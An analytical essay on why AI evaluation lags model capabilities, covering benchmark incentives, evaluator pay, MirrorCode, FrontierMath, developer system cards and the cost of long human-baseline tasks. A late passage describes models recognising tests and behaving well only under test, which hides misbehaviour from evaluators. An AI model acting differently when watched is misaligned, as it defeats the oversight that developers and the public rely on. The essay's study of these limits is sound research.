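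Where a paper is published also matters for a researcher's career. The first papers in the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks came out in a separate volume, but since 2022 the track's papers have been in the main conference proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*. A benchmark paper therefore looks like any other NeurIPS paper on a CV.

The track is only a rough guide to the amount of evaluation research, because a dataset may be for training models rather than testing them. In 2021, 55% of its papers introduced only datasets, 20% only benchmarks and 25% both.

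Estimates of how much AI research is evaluation depend on how evaluation papers are identified. *QuitoBench* (2026), which introduces a forecasting benchmark, counts the papers in each field whose titles contain certain words, including "benchmark", "new dataset" and "we present". This rule is easy to apply to thousands of papers, but it would miss *Humanity's Last Exam* and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It would probably include *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, a review that introduces no benchmark. Such counts are better for following one field over time than for estimating evaluation's share of all AI research.

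### Who gets the citations

Successful benchmarks are among the most cited works in the field. The best-known example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how a neural network's success on ImageNet in 2012 helped turn the field towards deep learning. Researchers who report a score on a benchmark usually cite its creators, so a popular test can gain citations for years.

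Papers that introduce methods can also win awards and attract many citations. In 2025 NeurIPS gave its Test of Time award to a 2015 paper with more than 56,700 citations, which introduced Faster R-CNN, a method for detecting objects in images.

The famous benchmarks are a poor guide to how much attention a typical benchmark gets. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that most areas of AI concentrate on fewer and fewer datasets, and that researchers at a few elite institutions made the dominant ones. The NeurIPS track accepted about 460 papers in 2024. If later researchers in each area report scores on only a few tests, most of those papers will get little attention.

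Researchers do not always make the tests that users most need. Eriksson and colleagues describe a study in which Blagec and colleagues compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI. The study found no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians most urgently wanted help with. A researcher looking for citations has more reason to choose a task that many other AI researchers already work on.

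### Little credit for checking and repairing

Evaluation researchers earn most of their rewards by making new tests. According to NeurIPS, 84% of the papers accepted to its datasets and benchmarks track in 2025 introduced new datasets, so at most 16% were audits, repairs or other work on existing data. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of 60 language model benchmarks, which found that saturation had become normal. They complain that the field responds by making new benchmarks instead of questioning its approach to evaluation.

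Researchers can publish a new benchmark without showing that it measures what it is meant to. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had a disputed definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

Peer review is a weak check on the items in a dataset. In a NeurIPS survey after the 2025 review round, 11% of the reviewers who responded said they had judged papers without looking directly at the datasets. Only 155 of the 2,680 reviewers replied, and those who did may be more careful than the rest.

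The organisers also noticed that reviewers gave benchmark papers high scores that were close together, so they asked senior reviewers to rank the papers as well. They thought the scores were high partly because a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than a method. Another possible reason is that errors in a dataset are harder to see, since a benchmark paper can read well even if many of its answers are wrong. FrontierMath, for example, had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI later corrected or removed.

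Fixing such errors takes a lot of work and earns little credit. Making most of the repairs to OSWorld took 20 person-months, a third of the length of a five-year doctorate, and produced a better version of an existing benchmark. If later papers cite only the original, someone who joined the project to repair it gets no citations for the work.

Researchers can get more credit for finding a striking flaw than for fixing 300 small ones. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2019 study of a model that seemed good at recognising collapsed lungs on X-rays but was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. When the researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. It regularly solved problems from before 5 September 2021 but none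 of the later ones, which suggested that it had memorised the answers.

Research on the faults of benchmarks is becoming more common. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on this subject, and more than half were from 2023 or later. Still, the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted about four times as many papers in 2024 alone. The comparison is rough because the collection wasn't meant to be complete and mostly left out criticism in papers that introduced new benchmarks.

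Benchmark makers also have little reason to help people check their work. Only four of the 24 benchmarks in the *BetterBench* study came with scripts for replicating the results. Writing those scripts takes time, and the scripts may help someone else find a mistake.

NeurIPS has tried to change these incentives. For 2026 it renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets, and NeurIPS (2026) explained that a paper could now consist entirely of criticising, redesigning or stress-testing existing evaluations, without introducing a model or beating an earlier result. The call for papers specifically mentions audits, reproductions and negative results. It also makes double-blind review the default, so authors and reviewers don't know each other's names.

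These rules will help only if reviewers apply them generously. In the 2025 survey, a quarter of the 851 authors who replied thought review quality needed to improve. Some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about practical value. A reviewer with that preference could still reject a careful audit for lacking originality.

Auditing a test at least produces a paper at the end, but maintenance continues for as long as people use the test. NeurIPS wants new datasets to remain available in the long term, but a dataset can stay online for years without anyone correcting its wrong answers.

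*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends citing datasets through permanent identifiers, as well as citing the papers about them. Websites that host datasets could also count citations, views and downloads. If every corrected version had its own identifier and list of contributors, the people who corrected it could get credit too. This would help their careers only if universities and other employers took such citations seriously when hiring.

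### Standing among researchers

Evidence that AI researchers look down on data work dates back to at least 2021, when Sambasivan and colleagues published an interview study. Eriksson and colleagues cite that study and a 2024 paper by Orr and Crawford as evidence that dataset work has lower status than model development. The 2021 study was about data quality rather than evaluation as such, but benchmark makers do some of the same work, such as collecting and labelling examples, so they may share some of its low status. Unlike people who clean training data, though, they also get a named test and often a public ranking.

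Eriksson and colleagues discuss a 2021 study by Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton in their account of the culture of benchmark-making. One of the values the study identified was "model work at the expense of data work".

Later evidence is mixed. *Artificial Hivemind*, which examined how much language models' answers to open-ended questions resemble one another, won one of the four best paper awards at NeurIPS in 2025. It came from the benchmarks track, which received about 8% of the submissions to the main and benchmarks tracks combined. A single award is weak evidence, especially as the judges may have wanted to recognise the track. Still, a benchmark paper would have had almost no chance of winning before 2021, when the conference accepted very few of them.

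The review by Eriksson and colleagues documents several complaints about incentives. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam wrote in 2023 of an "incentive mismatch" between careful evaluation and publishing new models or techniques. In 2019, Church and Hestness complained that AI was turning into a giant leaderboard, where publication depended more on numbers than on insight or explanation. Others have compared the competition to a sport.

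Branford and Kraft write that most of the prestige goes to the laboratories with the best scores. These laboratories gain citations, downloads and public trust. They are increasingly large and funded by industry, because competitive systems are so expensive to build. Companies will pay a lot for a good score. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

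These sources show that many researchers have noticed the same problem, but they can't show how common it is. Eriksson and colleagues searched for work on the limits of benchmarks by starting from one critical article and following its references and citations. Branford and Kraft base their argument on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of injustice and don't measure how much credit test makers get. A better study would compare the careers of researchers who began with benchmark papers and those who began with method papers of similar quality.

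Evaluation may have higher standing outside universities, among investors who follow METR's time horizons and developers looking for people to create training tasks. But they, too, respect researchers for creating successful new tests rather than for keeping old ones accurate.

### What evaluation jobs pay

Evaluation work can pay well. METR has advertised jobs at up to $503,000 a year, according to Business Standard, citing Business Insider. In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026), Celia Ford writes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as professors do.

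| Post | Employer | Published salary |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-paid advertised post | METR | Up to $503,000 |
| Entry-level research economist | Anthropic | Up to about $240,000–$370,000, calculated from professors' pay |
| Lead on a maths benchmark | Epoch AI | $200,000 |
| Professor of philosophy, political science or economics | US universities | $80,000–$124,000 (range of medians) |

The salaries for these jobs are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the top of its range, while Anthropic's is for an entry-level job in economics rather than machine learning. The professors don't teach computer science, which probably pays more. Developers may also give their staff shares, which could be worth more than the salary. A fair comparison would use researchers with the same experience in machine learning and include everything each employer offers them.

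METR could probably afford to pay very well. It had about 35 employees when Business Insider reported on its job advertisements. If each earned $503,000, salaries would cost about $17.6 million a year, and the $71 million in commitments that METR has since announced would cover them for about four years. But METR also has to pay for taxes, computing and other expenses.

Government testers have much less room to compete on pay. CAISI's entire $10 million budget would cover fewer than 20 people at METR's top salary, so low pay is a plausible obstacle to hiring there. Universities can offer publications and academic freedom, but on these figures someone with the right skills might have to give up most of their potential income to work at one.

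### Too little reward or too few people?

METR had already raised substantial funding, but had not yet announced the $71 million, when Beth Barnes said that it lacked talent rather than money. It seems to be short of people with the right skills, since offers of up to $503,000 should have largely solved the problem if low salaries were the main cause.

That shortage could still be a result of low rewards in the past. Many of today's experienced researchers chose their specialities when NeurIPS was accepting about 15 papers a year on datasets and benchmarking. Raising salaries now can't quickly produce people with five years' experience. Suppose 100 people are qualified, and a large pay rise persuades five others to switch to evaluation this year and 40 students to train for it over the next five years. METR would still have trouble hiring this year, although the number of evaluators would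 eventually increase by 45%.

METR's salaries may also be high because developers compete for the same people. In that case, evaluation could pay well and still be short of researchers, because capability work pays even more.

By June 2026, when Ford was writing, several outside experts had recently joined developers. The economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas left academic jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin also joined Google DeepMind. These moves show that developers can attract outside experts but are weak evidence about people who test models for a living.

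Ford thinks access to the companies may be even more tempting than the money, because outsiders can't see unreleased models or how a company makes its decisions. Universities can offer less access to leading models than they used to. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A university that raised its salaries still could not give an evaluator the newest models to study.

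An expert who joins a developer may keep doing evaluation, since developers run many tests of their own. But independent evaluation loses that expert, who may no longer be free to publish everything they find. Ford also worries about the independence of experts who stay outside but hope to work for a developer later. People sometimes move in the other direction, as Barnes did when she founded METR in 2022 after working at OpenAI and DeepMind.

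METR could publish how many qualified people apply, how many turn down an offer, and where they go instead, which would help show whether pay limits its hiring. If few qualified people apply, paying for training would probably help more than raising salaries again. If plenty apply but take jobs at AI developers, METR would need to know whether they did so for the money or for the chance to work with unreleased models.

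## Whether money or technical difficulty explains the lag

If evaluation lags because it lacks money, well-funded tests should keep up with the systems they measure. Developers' internal tests should hardly lag at all, because developers can afford almost any test. If evaluation lags because it is technically difficult, even well-funded tests should fall behind.

In practice, lack of money and technical difficulty are usually hard to tell apart. A rich company may neglect a test it could easily afford, which looks like technical failure from outside. A well-funded test may fall behind only because its makers started late. It therefore helps to know what test builders think delayed them, which MirrorCode's lead engineer has described in some detail.

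### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* presents a benchmark of long programming tasks, which Epoch built with METR and funded partly with a METR grant. The model gets the documentation for an existing program and a copy that it can run but not read. It must write its own version that produces exactly the same output, even on tests it never sees. Tom Adamczewski, the lead engineer, liked this design because he could make the tasks harder without changing the rules. The program to copy could be a ten-line utility or, in principle, the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines.

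On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski said the project could have used many more full-time engineers. He was the main person on it with a lot of engineering experience, and he thought having three engineers would have sped it up a lot. This favours the economic explanation, provided that Epoch could have found two more engineers.

But models solved many of the early tasks before Epoch released the benchmark. Adamczewski had expected the benchmark to be very hard, and concluded that a test maker can underestimate progress in AI even after allowing for it.

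*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, argued that METR could easily fix its shortage of long tasks because it had the money to buy more. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that long tasks are hard to make and "not just a monetary expense". He gave MirrorCode as an example, saying that it seemed to have partly saturated during development and that its tasks were less representative than the ones METR already had.

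More engineers would have given the tasks some headroom. If they had cut a nine-month project to four months, and time horizons double every four months, the finished tasks would have been tested on models with horizons less than half as long as those available at nine months. But a bad guess about which programs models would find hard could easily cancel that advantage.

The harder tasks were still difficult for models when the full version was released. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, dates that release to late July, three months after a preview. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the full version has 25 programs and that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, though every model failed the most complex tasks. Adjustable difficulty therefore seems to work, at least for tasks with an exact specification. The scores may be somewhat too high, because the original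 programs are open-source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and doubts that it explains most of the results, but can't rule out some effect.

### Tests with plenty of money

FrontierMath Tier 4 paid $7,500 a problem and lasted 14 months. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thinks effort can still make a benchmark last longer, and cites GPQA as an example. Several experts reviewed each GPQA question and tried questions from outside their own field. GPQA came out in late 2023 and by his estimate lasted about two years, while some supposedly hard maths tests saturated as soon as OpenAI's o1 appeared.

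Tier 4 also took a lot of expert effort, yet lasted little more than half as long. The two tests were tried on different generations of models, so comparing them can't show how much longer a test lasts when more effort goes into it. Tier 4 is also an imperfect test of whether money explains the lag, because its makers paid for only one set of problems. Keeping up with the models would take a steady supply of harder problems, and nobody seems to have funded that for long enough to see whether it works.

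Developers have the money to evaluate their models, but in 2026 they repeatedly reported that their own tests no longer settled a safety question. The clearest case is the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had a set of research tasks for ruling out that the model could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress, since a model that failed them could hardly do either. One task was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, and Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold. Anthropic concluded that the set "no longer provides evidence" that the model lacks these abilities.

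That left Anthropic with trends in past scores, a survey of 18 people and its staff's everyday experience with the model. One of the 18 thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, but it didn't do so.

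Anthropic had relied on a similar survey of 16 people for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in that survey. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the released model automating a dangerous field of research.

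Neither money nor technical difficulty explains a badly written survey. Adding a "<1%" option, for example, costs nothing. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that some problems with evaluation are fundamental but that better practice would solve many more, and poor survey design looks like one of the solvable ones. Even a well-written survey may be inaccurate, though, because METR doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work. If most of them err in the same direction, surveying 1,000 people instead of 16 won't correct the error.

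Anthropic's biology tests give the economic explanation more support. The company dropped several that an earlier model had saturated, and Mythos Preview passed the threshold for notable ability on most of the remaining automated tests. A more expensive trial, in which biologists had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol with a model's help, was not saturated. Experts counted an average of 4.3 critical mistakes from people using Mythos Preview and 6.6 from people using Opus 4.6, and Anthropic would have considered fewer than 1.8 notable. At $100 an hour, the time of the 12 people in the Mythos Preview group would cost $19,200, which is far more than an automated quiz costs but trivial for Anthropic.

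Later decisions were still hard, even with the extra room. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was still below the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, Anthropic reported that a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards had scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. That score was hard to interpret because the test, which covers running influence campaigns, appeared saturated and relied on simulation.

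OpenAI has had more success at replacing tests that are no longer useful. For GPT-5.4, it simulated hostile users in areas where its older safety tests had saturated, and it credits these simulations with further improvements. But in July 2026, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour that its existing tests hadn't caught in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff noticed the behaviour while monitoring the model in limited use, then paused access and wrote new tests based on what they had seen.

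The prediction that rich companies' tests won't lag is therefore wrong as it stands. A defender of the economic explanation could answer that developers still spend too little on tests, and no developer publishes a spending total that would refute this. The survey suggests that Anthropic could have done better cheaply, but OpenAI could hardly have paid for a test of behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

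METR offers a more recent test of whether money or technical difficulty explains the lag. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task suite it had enlarged in January "nearly saturated". METR then raised far more money and, despite its trouble finding researchers, reported several strong hires between March and June. In November it released much longer tasks, yet Kinniment and colleagues still found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The money has had only a few months to take effect, so results from another year or two would be much better evidence.

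### What longer time horizons cost

Time horizons make it possible to estimate when money stops being enough. Suppose METR wants ten tasks of 16 hours each, with three successful human attempts at each task, and pays $150 an hour. That rate is within the range METR has paid once bonuses are included. The cost is

10 tasks × 3 attempts × 16 hours × $150 = $72,000.

Newsroom America gives the doubling time of METR's original chart as four months. At that pace, evaluation tasks have to be eight times as long after one year and 64 times as long after two.

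| Months from now | Length of task | Time for one person | Cost of 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 2 days | $72,000 |
| 12 | 128 hours | About 3 weeks | $576,000 |
| 22 | About 700 hours | 4 months | About $3.2 million |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 6 months | $4.6 million |
| 36 | 8,192 hours | Almost 4 years | $36.9 million |

The table assumes 40-hour weeks, constant pay and no failed attempts. If half the attempts fail, the costs double. The table also leaves out the cost of writing and checking the tasks and the staff time needed to organise the attempts. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* said the incomplete set of human times for METR's older tasks had taken several researcher-years.

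Even so, METR could pay for the next two years, since $4.6 million is about 6% of the $71 million in commitments it raised in 2026. Developers could pay for much longer. It would be more than four years before the cost reached 0.1% of the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026, and by then each attempt would take a person about 77 years.

Time limits evaluators long before money does. After about 22 months, a task at the limit of what models can do will take a person four months, which is also how long the models' time horizon takes to double. If an evaluator waits until models reach that point before hiring people to do the task, the horizon will have doubled again by the time the result comes in, and paying more won't let one person finish a four-month task in a week.

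Starting early helps. METR (2026) says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. On the assumptions in the table, an evaluator who started today could have human completion times ready in 34 months for tasks of up to about 5,900 hours, just as models reached that length. For longer tasks, the results would be late even if work began today.

Thirty attempts of 5,900 hours each would cost about $27 million, and the evaluator would have to spend it all on the assumption that the trend will continue. It would also need 30 engineers willing to work on one artificial task for almost three years without help from AI. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers even for tasks that take several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs.

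The models also need time. One MirrorCode attempt lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, and the public leaderboard now stops each attempt after seven days. SecureBio had access to OpenAI's Astra model for six calendar days before the model's release. An evaluator with six days of access couldn't finish a full-length MirrorCode attempt, although it could easily afford one.

### Ways round the human baseline

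The cheapest alternative is to estimate how long people would take. Epoch did this for MirrorCode, and Adamczewski describes the times as guesses. MirrorCode's best-known task is to rebuild gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At $150 an hour, one human attempt would cost between $12,000 and $102,000, which estimating avoids. But the longest estimate is 8.5 times the shortest, a difference equal to about a year of progress with a doubling time of four months.

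An evaluator could also give the task to a team. Four people might finish 700 hours of work in a month, at the same total cost as one person if they lose no time coordinating. But if a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, the task will take at least 140 hours, or three and a half weeks, however many people work on it. A team's hours are also a slightly different measure from one person's, because nobody on the team has to learn the whole project.

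Some commenters would stop measuring tasks in human hours altogether. One reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* suggests training AI systems to judge how hard a task is, or studying how people use AI in real work. The commenter thought METR might then be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a model's time horizon is above 200 hours.

Optimisation tasks avoid the problem because they have no natural ceiling. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training, and AlgoTune, which measures how much it can speed up numerical programs. A human result is useful for comparison, but these tests still distinguish between models that have surpassed that result.

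Unsolved problems don't need a human completion time either, since no human has solved them. The evaluator only has to recognise a right answer. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the FAQ for the Open Problems benchmark, the typical solution is a mathematical object that is very hard to find but easy for a program to check, such as the factors of an enormous number. Epoch tests each checking program on similar problems with known solutions. It also sells access to the programs, and as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer.

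Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so even a perfect system would fail that share. Because answers must be checkable, the set also favours number theory and combinatorics and excludes many important questions. Epoch notes that AI may be unusually good at the kind of problem that remains.

### Difficulties that money reduces least

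A test can be expensive and difficult, and have correct answers, yet still measure the wrong thing. METR found that models' time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, and it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. Money could pay for separate measurements in every field, but it would do less to make test tasks resemble real jobs. METR writes self-contained tasks so that they are fair to both people and models, whereas most real work draws on knowledge of the project.

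This may affect the trend as well as the level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares projections from METR's chart with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the projections implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so this is mainly evidence about one company over four months.

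GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, shows that a large budget can do little about the technical difficulty of evaluation. Adamczewski guesses that it cost millions of dollars, and OpenAI hoped it would give early warning of automation. Models now nearly saturate it, but productivity statistics haven't changed to match. Burnham thinks the name encouraged people to expect too much, because the tasks are self-contained and a high score shows only that a model can do tasks like those. OpenAI could pay for good tasks, but it couldn't find out that way how much of a real job consists of them.

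Evaluators can make tests more realistic by paying people to grade open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from the freelancing website Upwork, and graders decide whether the client would have accepted the model's version. Models were still far from saturating it when Burnham discussed it. He also recommends using existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI systems' proofs by the same rules as students' proofs, and he thinks conferences, law reviews and short-story contests could do something similar. These tests would be slower and more expensive. Graders would also disagree about long projects, so adding more of them might not make the score clearer.

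Models can also recognise tests, which OpenAI says has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, warned that the company was losing the ability to find out what models do when they think nobody is watching.

Spending more on the same tests would not fix the errors that arise when a model recognises it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It will misbehave in 0.1% of test runs. Running a hundred times as many tests would measure that rate more precisely, but it would still be a tenth of the rate in ordinary tasks. Spending on more realistic tests might lower the share that the model recognises, but evaluators would find it hard to measure the reduction, since a model may behave well whether or not it has recognised the test.

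For this sort of question, METR put little weight on behavioural benchmarks when it assessed internal models at four developers, and relied more on real incidents and on what training rewards. OpenAI now combines testing with limited, monitored use. Both approaches need access to the company more than money, and monitoring finds a problem only once the model is doing real work. Test results are still somewhat informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

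The remaining difficulty is checking work that is too good or too complicated for experts to judge. Outside mathematics and programming, often no program can check whether an answer is right. Experts can still check models' work in some fields. They found serious gaps in the biological plans people made with Mythos Preview, and in METR's November tests models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

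Anthropic has already met a version of the problem when judging whether a model could do AI research. It decided that Mythos Preview couldn't replace its senior researchers, largely because staff who used the model every day didn't think it could. It acknowledged that it couldn't easily show outsiders the basis for this judgment, because the model did very well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test. If this is generally true, buying more formal tests will mostly produce tests that models pass, while the important weaknesses remain in work that nobody has managed to define.

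### Epoch's case for optimism

Burnham and Adamczewski don't think these problems doom benchmarks. Burnham suggests measuring the benchmark budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. A test that costs millions of dollars sounds extravagant compared with an academic grant, but it is a small expense for an industry that spends hundreds of billions. Adamczewski adds that good tests become more valuable as their cost rises, because if every other benchmark had saturated, people would pay a great deal for the one that hadn't.

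The cost estimate for time horizons supports their claim about affordability. But it doesn't show that anyone will pay, since the maker of a public test captures little of its value, and it doesn't address attempts that take years.

They also dispute that new tests have to be expensive. At a staff retreat, Epoch labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Burnham thinks one person can still make an interesting visual test in a week. For larger projects, he would release a small sample early and see how models do before building the rest, which might have exposed MirrorCode's easy tasks sooner. He also thinks a benchmark that models solve on the day it comes out is still worthwhile, because it confirms something people had only suspected about the models.

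AI can also speed up building evaluations. Adamczewski reluctantly guessed that it makes him about twice as fast. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for Epoch's chess-puzzle benchmark while Burnham looked at the puzzles and said what was wrong with them. But models are poor at thinking of good tasks. Burnham wasn't impressed by the open problems they suggested. Adamczewski was similarly unimpressed by the programs they suggested for MirrorCode, though he noticed some improvement with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed in November.

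If half the work of building a benchmark is coding and AI makes that half ten times faster, while the other half is human judgement and takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Burnham guessed that AI might be able to build a whole benchmark on request six months to three years from then, and leaned towards the later date.

Test-builders may also need a twofold speed-up just to keep pace with capabilities. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If test-building and capabilities both go twice as fast, models will improve as much while a test is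 being built as they did before. The lag would shrink only if AI helped test-builders more than model-builders, and at present it helps test-builders least with choosing the tasks.

### How far money would reduce each cause

The table lists the causes from those that money would reduce most to those it would reduce least. The ratings are judgements based on these cases.

| Cause of lag | How far money would reduce it | What else it would take |
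|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks of days or weeks | A great deal | People who can write and check them |
| Faulty questions and graders | A great deal | Reviewers who know the subject |
| Tests that saturate within months | Considerably, if funding continues | Better guesses about what models will soon find easy |
| Human times for tasks of several months | Partly | An early start, or acceptance of rough estimates |
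| Test tasks that differ from real jobs | Partly | Realistic settings and agreement on what good work is |
| Weak staff surveys | Slightly, and the fixes are cheap | Better questions, and evidence besides people's impressions |
| Too little time before release | Very little | Longer access, by agreement or by law |
| Answers that experts can't check | Very little, outside fields with checkable answers | New ways to recognise good work |
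| Models that recognise tests | Very little | Monitoring of real use, or methods that don't depend on how a model behaves under test |
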